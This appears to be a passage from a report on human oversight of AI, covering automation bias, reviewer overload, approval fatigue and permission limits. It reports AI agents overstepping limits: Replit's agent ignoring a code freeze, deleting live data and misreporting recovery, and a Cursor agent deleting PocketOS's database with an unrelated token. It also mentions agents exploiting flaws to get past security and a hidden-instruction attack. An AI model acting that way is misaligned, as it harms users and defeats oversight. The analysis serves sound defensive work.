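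Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses in 30% of cases when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25–31% when they saw only the diagnosis. These figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The AI also happened to be right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When the researchers compared only cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

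The list of five diagnoses seems to have done harm. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63–80% of cases. They may have felt that the list covered everything worth considering. Each format included only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so the exact figures could depend heavily on which cases the AI got wrong. Even so, the results give an agency little reason to expect that explanations alone will help its reviewers catch more errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

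Short training has not clearly worked either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The course may have helped somewhat, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, but it did not fully protect them from the errors. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists gave the AI's estimates the wrong weight even after reading about its strengths and limits, studying 50 examples of its output and answering the required questions correctly.

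More specific training might do better. Rigissa Megalokonomou, a researcher on the Greek experiment, told Monash Business School that trainers need to show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, not just tell them that AI can be wrong. Her team is developing such a course for teachers but has not yet reported results.

An organisation can also plant known errors among the real cases to keep reviewers alert. The nearest evidence comes from Beck and colleagues, who randomly assigned participants to see either three wrong suggestions or three right ones at the start. Which set they saw made no clear difference to how many later errors they caught. The chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants also made no clear difference. The experiment did not test telling reviewers which planted errors they had missed, which may be the most useful part of the method.

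Planting errors is easier to justify as a way to measure how often reviewers catch them. If the agency plants 50 wrong drafts in a month's work and caseworkers catch 35, it can estimate its catch rate at 70%, with a plausible range of about 56% to 81%. It must intercept the other 15 before they go out. The planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. A test using only swapped digits might give a catch rate of 82% at an agency whose caseworkers catch only 31% of misread rules.

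Little evidence suggests that asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer improves accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues had some of their radiologists read every X-ray first without the AI and then with it, and found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses. In the trial of GPT-4 with 70 doctors, the results slightly favoured showing the AI's answer first. Recording a first judgement is still useful, because the organisation can then count how often reviewers abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's.

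The effort it takes to disagree is easier to change. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Where missed errors do more harm than needless changes, an agency could let caseworkers reject a draft with one click and have someone else fix it. Or it could make approving take as much work as rejecting, for example by asking caseworkers to type in the income from the payslip before they approve a letter. The second design would also force caseworkers to open the payslip, but nobody seems to have tested it in a benefits office.

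Making the evidence easier to check may be the most promising approach. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. AI has more reliably helped doctors find cancers and polyps than reason through complicated cases. Sánchez suggests this is because doctors can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, whereas checking a diagnosis takes almost as much thought as making one. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, the agency should have its software show the exact payslip line behind each income figure, and the exact rule behind each decision, next to the sentence that relies on them.

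## What happens when there is more to review than reviewers can handle

Even reviewers with the right evidence and the authority to act on it have limited time. Review capacity is the number of cases they can examine properly in a given period. When more cases arrive than that, either cases wait or each gets less attention, and some may get none.

Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers can spend four minutes on each of 10,000 drafts a day, and the number rises to 15,000. If they still take four minutes, the queue grows by 5,000 drafts a day, and after a five-day week a new draft waits two and a half working days for review. If they instead finish each day's drafts that day, they have 2 minutes 40 seconds for each. In Lijo's model of checking, if errors take five minutes on average to find, the share they catch would fall from 55% to 41%. If 2% of drafts contain an error, the agency would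 send 176 wrong letters a day instead of 90, nearly twice as many for a 50% increase in drafts.

A backlog is easier to notice than a drop in the quality of review, because managers can count the letters waiting and claimants call to complain. If reviewers kept up by checking each letter less carefully, no backlog would form and the agency's figures for letters approved per hour would rise.

### How a queue grows

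Queueing theory has a simple formula for waiting. It assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, and that a team handles them one at a time, taking a randomly varying time over each. Then

average time from request to answer = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

When 90 requests arrive each hour, a team that can clear 100 an hour takes 6 minutes on average to answer each one, including the 36 seconds it spends working on it. When 99 arrive, it takes an hour. This happens because requests come in bunches, and a team with almost no spare time takes very long to recover from each bunch. Giving 10% more work to a team that is already busy 90% of the time therefore makes people wait ten times as long.

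If a team can review 100 requests an hour, the queue grows whenever more than that arrive. If 150 arrive each hour for two hours, 100 will be left waiting. When arrivals return to 90 an hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 10 an hour, so it needs ten hours to catch up. With enough staff to review 110 an hour, the team would have 80 requests waiting after the surge and would catch up in four hours. Cutting the number of requests by a tenth throughout would work slightly better than adding those staff.

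### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

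Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog.

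The delays also affected people who had never booked Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders. Dispatchers spent 2 hours 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline.

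The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. A backlog would produce this pattern because it outlasts the surge that caused it. Traffic jams could also have kept cars stuck.

Koopman, the specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having problems. Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have. He also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may waste time on a car that cannot move until the one in front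 does.

Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale. A company with a few dozen cars can have them send a request whenever they encounter something unusual. A larger fleet sends more requests, which is manageable while they are independent, because busy moments in one district tend to coincide with quiet ones in another. But in a power cut, hundreds of cars run into the same problem at once. The formula for waiting assumes independent requests, so a team sized for the ordinary workload will be far too small for such an event.

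The harm a delay causes depends on what happens in the meantime. A draft letter can sit in a queue for an hour without harming anyone, but a car waiting in a junction blocks other people. Waymo could therefore reduce the harm by moving waiting cars out of traffic, as well as by responding to their requests sooner.

By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. The second change removes some human checks. That may be sensible, since remote assistants also make mistakes, as one did in the Austin school bus case three weeks after the power cut. But the safety of the change depends on how well the cars handle a crossing on their own. Outsiders also know little about how much the cars rely on help. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Waymo and six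 other companies refused to tell Senator Edward Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and San Francisco's mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). This does not show that Waymo's remote assistants were overloaded again, since large crowds can block traffic in other ways.

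### Approving by habit

Waymo's cars waited for an answer, but when people can clear a request with one click, they tend to keep up with the queue by paying less attention.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before running a command or changing a file on their computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

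Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, which may mean that they think harder about one large decision than about many small ones. But people can also reject a plan because they want something else.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. An automated check that uses a model to decide whether each command is safe blocked 89% of the same commands.

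The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, which probably lowered their catch rate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since an agent that stops less often is more useful to its customers. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

The testers would have added little as a second check. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the two checks would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the automated check alone. Commands that are hard for software to recognise as dangerous seem to be hard for an inattentive person too.

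Anthropic has now made the automated check the default for most individual and team users, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It often identified an action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

Many users had already stopped approving every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had gone from being approvers to being monitors, in the terms used for the benefits agency.

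Anthropic sees this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be right that experienced users save their attention for when it matters. But the interruption rate does not show whether they step in before a harmful command runs. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. By Anthropic's classification, 32% supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that does not pause for approval also does more in each turn, so users have more to interrupt.

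### Cigna's bulk denials

Professional reviewers can also have too little time to review anything. The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in deciding claims. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. One medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

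At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 doctors for two months. Nobody could read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors signed without reviewing each claim. Better training or clearer explanations would not have helped them catch wrong denials.

Patients sued Cigna, and the case is still open. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that Cigna denied insurance claims in batches "without meaningful medical review" after promising that doctors would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke the law and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, but ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not bring some of the legal claims. According to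 Courthouse News, Cigna had said that PxDx did not evaluate those three patients' insurance claims.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna did anything wrong. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides signed in August, shows that they were still questioning witnesses and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The patients' lawyers were due to ask the court in late October to let them represent a wider group of customers.

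### More code than people can read

Programmers usually submit a change to shared software as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the main code. AI has made such changes much quicker to write. The best data on how this affects reviewers come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

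The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

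These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the period. The number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, so reviewers were doing more, but the number with no human review grew much faster, from about 11 to about 99.

Longer waits coincided with thinner review. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

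The reduction in human review has not visibly lowered the company's code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The automated reviewers may have been good enough, or the missing human reviews may never have caught much. But these measures don't capture undiscovered defects or code that will be hard to maintain, so it is too early to conclude that reducing human review was harmless.

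Other evidence is mixed. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software analytics. As their teams adopted more AI, the median review took more than five times as long and incidents per pull request more than tripled. In a LeadDev survey, however, 29% of respondents said AI made reviews take longer, 24% said it saved time and 47% saw no change. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said time for reviewing code was "not factored into anything". Reviewers have good reason to hurry if managers count only what people produce.

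Adding an automated reviewer does not necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that software maintainers had more work overall after adopting GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. Contributors submitted many more changes in the first month, and bots submitted steadily more after that. An agency that speeds up its first check should likewise expect more cases to reach the next one.

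### When fewer checks are safer

If reviewers cannot examine everything properly, an organisation may prevent more harm by having them examine less. But an organisation that wants to employ fewer reviewers could use the same argument to justify doing so. Whether examining less prevents harm depends largely on whether reviewers get to spend the time saved on the items they still examine.

Suppose the agency goes back to 10,000 drafts a day, identifies a safer half that contains only 20 of the 200 errors, and stops reviewing that half. The table again uses Lijo's model.

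| Arrangement | Drafts reviewed | Minutes per draft | Hours of review | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Review everything | 10,000 | 4 | 667 | 90 |
| Review the riskier half with all the staff | 5,000 | 8 | 667 | 56 |
| Review the riskier half with half the staff | 5,000 | 4 | 333 | 101 |

The agency sends far fewer wrong letters than before if it keeps all its staff, but more if it keeps only half. It could cut review hours by about 40% before errors returned to their original level, so a smaller cut would both save money and reduce errors. With a larger cut, the agency might still decide that the savings justify the extra errors, but it would be wrong to call the change a safety measure, and claimants would be harmed by the errors.

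The benefit of selective review also depends on choosing the right drafts to review. If the supposedly safer half contained 100 of the 200 errors, the agency would send 120 wrong letters even when fully staffed. It therefore needs to test how it chooses on drafts whose errors it already knows, and to sample the drafts it stops reviewing.

By these standards, Anthropic has a fairly good case for replacing most permission prompts, because it compared the old check with the new one on the same dangerous commands. The company studied by He and colleagues has a weaker case for moving much of its review to software, because flat rates of undone changes do not show whether the software catches the errors that people used to catch. If the allegations against Cigna are true, its bulk denials had neither justification, since the doctors did not spend the time they saved on harder claims within the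 same batches.

Organisations can also control how much work reaches reviewers. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners. They were willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, came with a stated reason and test results, and had someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Requiring these things makes the author of a change do work that would otherwise fall on the reviewer.

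When reviewers still can't keep up, the remaining option is to produce less for them to review. The benefits agency could stop its model from drafting new letters whenever more than a day's work is waiting for review, and send urgent cases straight to caseworkers. It would have to choose the limit before a busy week puts anyone under pressure to raise it.

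## Permissions, test environments and undo: limits that need no reviewer

Some controls limit the damage from a mistake even if nobody notices it. A daily withdrawal limit of £300 on a bank card restricts how much a thief can take, even if the owner hasn't noticed the card is missing. An organisation can similarly restrict what an AI agent can reach, how much it can do in a day and which of its actions are permanent. Agents need such limits more than drafting tools do, because an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone reads about the first.

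### Cleaning up old records

Suppose the benefits agency asks an agent to delete the records of 400,000 claims that closed more than ten years ago. Open claims have no closing date, and the agent's command treats a missing date as a very old one, so it also selects 100,000 open claims.

In a workflow without limits, the agent uses an administrator's account in the live database because that was quickest to set up. It deletes all 500,000 records within seconds. To free more space, it also deletes the backups, which the same account can reach. The next payment run skips 100,000 people, causing £8 million of harm at £80 each. Staff have to rebuild the claims from letters and bank statements.

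Now suppose the same agent makes the same mistake in a workflow with limits. It first runs the command on a test copy, where the mistake harms nobody, but no one looks closely at the result. In the live database, the agent's account can archive records but not delete them. Archiving hides a record from the payments system, but a clerk can restore it. The account can archive at most 5,000 records a day. If open claims are spread evenly through the list, about 1,000 of them are archived on the first day. Claimants phone about missing payments, and a clerk restores their records. The harm is at most £80,000 for each day before someone stops the agent.

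The agency could avoid even that with a database rule that blocks archiving any claim with a payment in the last three months. The rule would work even though nobody knew about the faulty command. The daily cap, however, makes a correct clean-up take 80 days instead of a few seconds. That delay hardly matters for ten-year-old records, but a similar cap on payments could leave people without rent money.

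### What each limit reduces and costs

Narrow permissions let an agent do only what its task requires, such as reading and archiving claims. Any other action fails, so mistakes that need a forbidden action can't be carried out. Someone has to work out which permissions each task needs, and legitimate work stops whenever they leave one out.

A separate test system lowers the average harm, since a mistake there spoils only a copy. It can also lower the error rate in the live system if someone checks the test results, for example by asking why the command selected 500,000 records instead of 400,000. The agency has to pay for a second system and keep it similar to the first. Copying real claims into the test system creates another place where personal data can leak. Invented claims avoid that problem but may lack the oddities, such as missing dates, that cause errors.

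Capping payment size lowers the average harm, and capping the number of actions per day lowers the share of errors acted on before someone steps in. Both caps can delay legitimate work at busy times.

Staged release means applying a change to a small group first, such as the claims from one town, and extending it if nothing goes wrong. It also lowers the share of errors acted on before they are corrected, but it slows the launch and requires running two versions for a time. If neither people nor software would notice trouble in the first group, staged release only postpones the harm. Large organisations have the most to gain. One bad release can affect millions of customers at companies like Amazon, whose recent outages have caused a dispute over AI's role (Fortune, 2026).

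Requiring a second approval for irreversible actions lowers the share of errors that checks miss. This limit involves a reviewer, but if the reviewer is away, the action doesn't happen. It takes staff time and delays the action, and an organisation should probably reserve it for rare actions, because people who approve requests all day tend to do it out of habit.

Backups lower the average harm by making a loss temporary. The agent must not have access to them, or one mistake can destroy both the data and the copy. The agency has to pay for storage and practise restoring the data, and it will still lose anything entered since the last backup. If the agency is deleting old claims to protect people's privacy, backups also partly defeat that purpose, because they keep copies of the claims.

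### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from instructions in plain language. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business network SaaStr, was trying it out when it deleted data from his live database.

According to SaaStr, Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code, and when some database queries returned no results, it ran destructive commands on live business data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he could not reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data anyway.

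The agent therefore made at least three mistakes: it ignored the freeze, deleted data without being asked, and gave wrong advice about recovery. But it could delete live data only because the preview and live versions of the app used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised. With a separate development database, the same commands would have destroyed test data. Lemkin's eleven warnings were only text for the model to read, but denying the agent permission to delete data would have made the commands fail.

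Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July that such a deletion "should never be possible", in a post quoted by NDTV. He promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit had begun to separate development and live databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent before it can make any. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the live database but cannot change it.

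Masad also pointed out that users could already restore a whole project with one click. The Stack criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim that he could not. Customers should learn how to restore their data before they need to, rather than rely on instructions from the agent that deleted it.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder described what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in a public statement (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

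To do this the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups that Crane knew about were gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest other copy he could find was three months old.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. It also used a token meant for another purpose and did not check what the volume contained. When Crane asked why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation may not describe what led to its action, but the request it sent is clear evidence of what it did.

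Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to his Railway account. He complained that every Railway token worked this way. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but admitted that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Limiting this token to one project might not have saved the database if the live data belonged to that project. PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses but not delete storage.

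PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent got out of it with a token that worked everywhere. A cap on the number of requests would not have helped, since one request was enough to do the damage. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but a deletion requested by software took effect at once.

On Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data from separate off-site backups it kept for disasters, but too late to prevent Saturday's disruption. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed that the recovery took 30 minutes once his team had connected with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.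 By then, Crane had waited more than 30 hours to learn whether recovery was possible.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, and it now delays deleting the backups too. It also said it would make each token's access level clearer. Crane wanted a stricter check that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message. This would have stopped the deletion if the person replying had read the message properly. It would also interrupt customers' legitimate deletion scripts, which, as Abdelwahab explains, rely on Railway carrying out their requests without further steps. A delay seems the better default because it lets the scripts keep working and gives people time to undo a mistake. Confirmation makes more sense for deletions that nobody can reverse.

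Abdelwahab's assurance that the problem "can't happen moving forward" is too strong. Railway has made it much harder to lose a whole volume this way, but an agent with broad account access might still damage records in a database, and a delay on deleting volumes would not restore them.

These accounts come from people with reputations and customers to protect, though the accounts agree on the main events. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents delete live data, but they do show that a test environment and written instructions are weak protection when the agent can reach live data by another route.

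### Binance, October 2026

Anyone who takes over an AI tool can use the access its owner gave it. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), thieves took over the computer of an engineer at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. On 20 October 2026, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other developers' systems. On 29 October, they stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange.

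Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool, not the attacker's use of AI. In his view, the other steps, including the misuse of an overly broad permission to deploy software, required no AI model. If he is right, much of the remedy, such as narrowing permissions, already made sense before Binance introduced any AI.

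Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said in November that the company had instead loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, and would now limit employees to the information their jobs require (EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026)). She also said that excessive access granted for AI tools may have contributed to the theft, although Binance has not determined the final technical cause (InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026)).

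Binance also lost time during the theft because it had to improvise ways to revoke access (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). An organisation that gives an AI tool access to its systems should therefore know how to revoke that access and have practised doing so.

An attacker could target the benefits agency without breaking into a computer, using a letter that contains hidden instructions for the model to send out other claimants' bank details. If the drafting tool can open only the file it is working on and cannot send anything itself, the attacker gains little even when the model follows the instructions.

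### Objections to tight limits

Tight limits can remove much of an agent's value. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal that agents respond first when a live computer system fails and call a person only if they cannot fix the fault. This would spare engineers many night-time calls, but the agents would need permission to act on the live system on their own. If they could only write reports, a service that failed at night would stay down until someone woke up.

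A company can reduce this conflict by letting the agent take actions that are easy to reverse, such as restarting a server, and withholding permission to delete data. That will not always be enough. Hochstein mainly worries that an agent facing an unusual fault will try one permitted repair after another and make things worse, leaving engineers with a harder problem than the original. A cap on the number of attempts would at least bring the engineers in sooner.

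Staff may also work around limits that slow them down. A developer at the benefits agency who has to wait two days for each new permission could be tempted to give the agent an administrator's password. People also grant too much access by accident. Crane's token allowed more access than he knew, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's easiest option produced it. Making narrow access the quickest choice will probably work better than rules against broad access. Replit did this by making a separate development database the default, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes.

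Even an agent that stays within its limits can do serious harm. Replit's agent cannot change a live database directly, but when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the live database. If the agent deleted a table during development, the user may delete the live table too by clicking "publish". Small errors can also add up. A £500 cap on each payment change would not stop the benefits agency's model from underpaying 10,000 people by £20 each, a total of £200,000.

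Capable agents may also break through limits. Hochstein describes incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents exploited unknown software flaws to get past internal security. A barrier that stopped last year's agent may therefore not stop its successor. But the agent at PocketOS needed only a working token, which it found in a file it could already read. Removing such tokens is a sensible place to start, because it is much easier than defending against undiscovered flaws.

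## How failures are detected, and how long it takes

A daily cap limits the harm a mistake does each day, so the total depends on how many days pass before somebody notices. In the archived benefit claims example, harm of up to £80,000 a day could reach £2.4 million if nobody noticed for 30 days.

Detection time runs from the start of a failure until someone able to respond knows of it. Suppose the benefits agency's drafting tool starts to use an out-of-date table of rates on 3 March. The agency's software saves every letter, so there is a record of the failure from the first day, but nobody notices it until 24 March, when a complaints clerk sees the same wrong rate in several letters. On 26 March the clerk tells the manager who can switch off the tool, so the detection time is 23 days. A developer doesn't find the old table until 2 April, but the manager can stop the letters without knowing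 the cause.

Records also have to be kept for longer than failures take to detect. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reviews the computer break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Some intruders stay hidden for nearly 400 days, but a standard policy is to delete logs after 90, so the victims may never learn how the intruder got in. Similarly, if the benefits agency kept its letters but not the rates, instructions and model version behind them, it could see that a letter was wrong but not why.

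### Why AI failures can stay silent

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a silent failure as one in which an AI agent leaves its task incomplete but produces no error message and does not slow down. A letter with the wrong amount is similarly silent. Monitoring software for ordinary computer services mostly looks for failed requests and delays. For example, one Microsoft monitor raises an alarm when more than 4% of a service's requests fail within an hour. It would count a request that produced a letter with the wrong amount as successful.

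*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, so the gap may have narrowed since. But part of the gap probably comes from the nature of the failures. In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the service ran normally but returned bad output, and users often reported these incidents.

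Users can easily miss a pattern of errors when the errors are spread across many people. If 25 of the 5,000 people who use a service each day get a wrong answer, each of them sees one mistake and has little reason to suspect there are others.

Sometimes nobody learns the right answer. If the agency's tool wrongly tells a student that students cannot get housing benefit, the student may never apply, so there will be no case file to correct. Someone who is overpaid may not notice, or may choose not to report it. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore undercount its errors, especially those that favour claimants.

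*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls detection immediate if an alarm sounds within minutes, delayed if it takes hours or days, and silent if someone finds the failure weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent. This share can't be applied to AI failures in general, because the incidents came from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and companies' own reports, which seldom mention a fault that an alarm stopped within minutes. Bajaj also defines one of the six types of failure as always silent.

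Bajaj's distinction between incidental and structural blindness is more useful. Blindness is incidental if the organisation could detect the failure by adding a check it can already run, and structural if no analysis of its existing data would reveal the failure. The benefits agency already has the data to compare the amounts in its letters with its actual payments. To find students who never applied, it would need new information, for instance from phoning a sample of people who asked about the benefit and then did nothing.

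### How many outputs to check

Suppose the agency also runs an online assistant that answers 5,000 questions a day without human review, and that 0.5% of its answers are wrong. An auditor reads a random sample. If the sample contains *n* answers, then

chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The auditor has to read 598 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong one. At 20 a day this takes 30 days, in which the assistant gives 750 wrong answers. The average wait is ten days, but an agency that plans for the average will often wait longer.

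If the auditor read 100 answers a day, the 30 days would fall to six and the 750 wrong answers to 150. If instead only 0.1% of answers were wrong, the auditor would need 150 days at the original pace, and the assistant would still give 750 wrong answers in that time. The total depends almost entirely on the share of answers the auditor reads, originally 1 in 250. Random sampling is therefore a poor defence against errors that are rare but very harmful.

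The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, participants caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply a rule. An auditor who did no better would need 97 days, during which the assistant would give more than 2,400 wrong answers.

Sampling works much better if errors are concentrated in one group and the auditor samples that group. Suppose all 25 of the day's wrong answers go to students, who ask 50 questions a day. An auditor who read five of the answers to students would have a 97% chance of finding an error. The agency cannot know in advance which group will have the problem, but it can sample a few answers from every group instead of sampling only from the total.

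Finding one error also does not show that anything has changed, because every model makes some errors. If the assistant's normal error rate is 0.5% and a fault doubles it, the month's 600 checks will find six errors on average instead of three. A manager who investigates only when there are seven or more will have a false alarm in about 3% of normal months, but will notice the doubling in only 39% of months with the fault. Investigating at five or more would catch the fault in about 70% of those months, but would cause a false alarm in nearly 20% of normal ones.

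### Who notices first

The table compares five ways in which an organisation can learn of a failure. The speeds are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Source | Usual speed | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic metrics | Minutes to hours | Wrong outputs that look normal |
| Sampled audits | Days to months | Rare errors, and errors the auditor cannot recognise |
| User complaints | Hours to months | Errors that users cannot see or that benefit them |
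| Staff concerns | Before release or within days | Problems outside the staff's own work |
| Outside investigators | Months to years | Failures that never attract attention |

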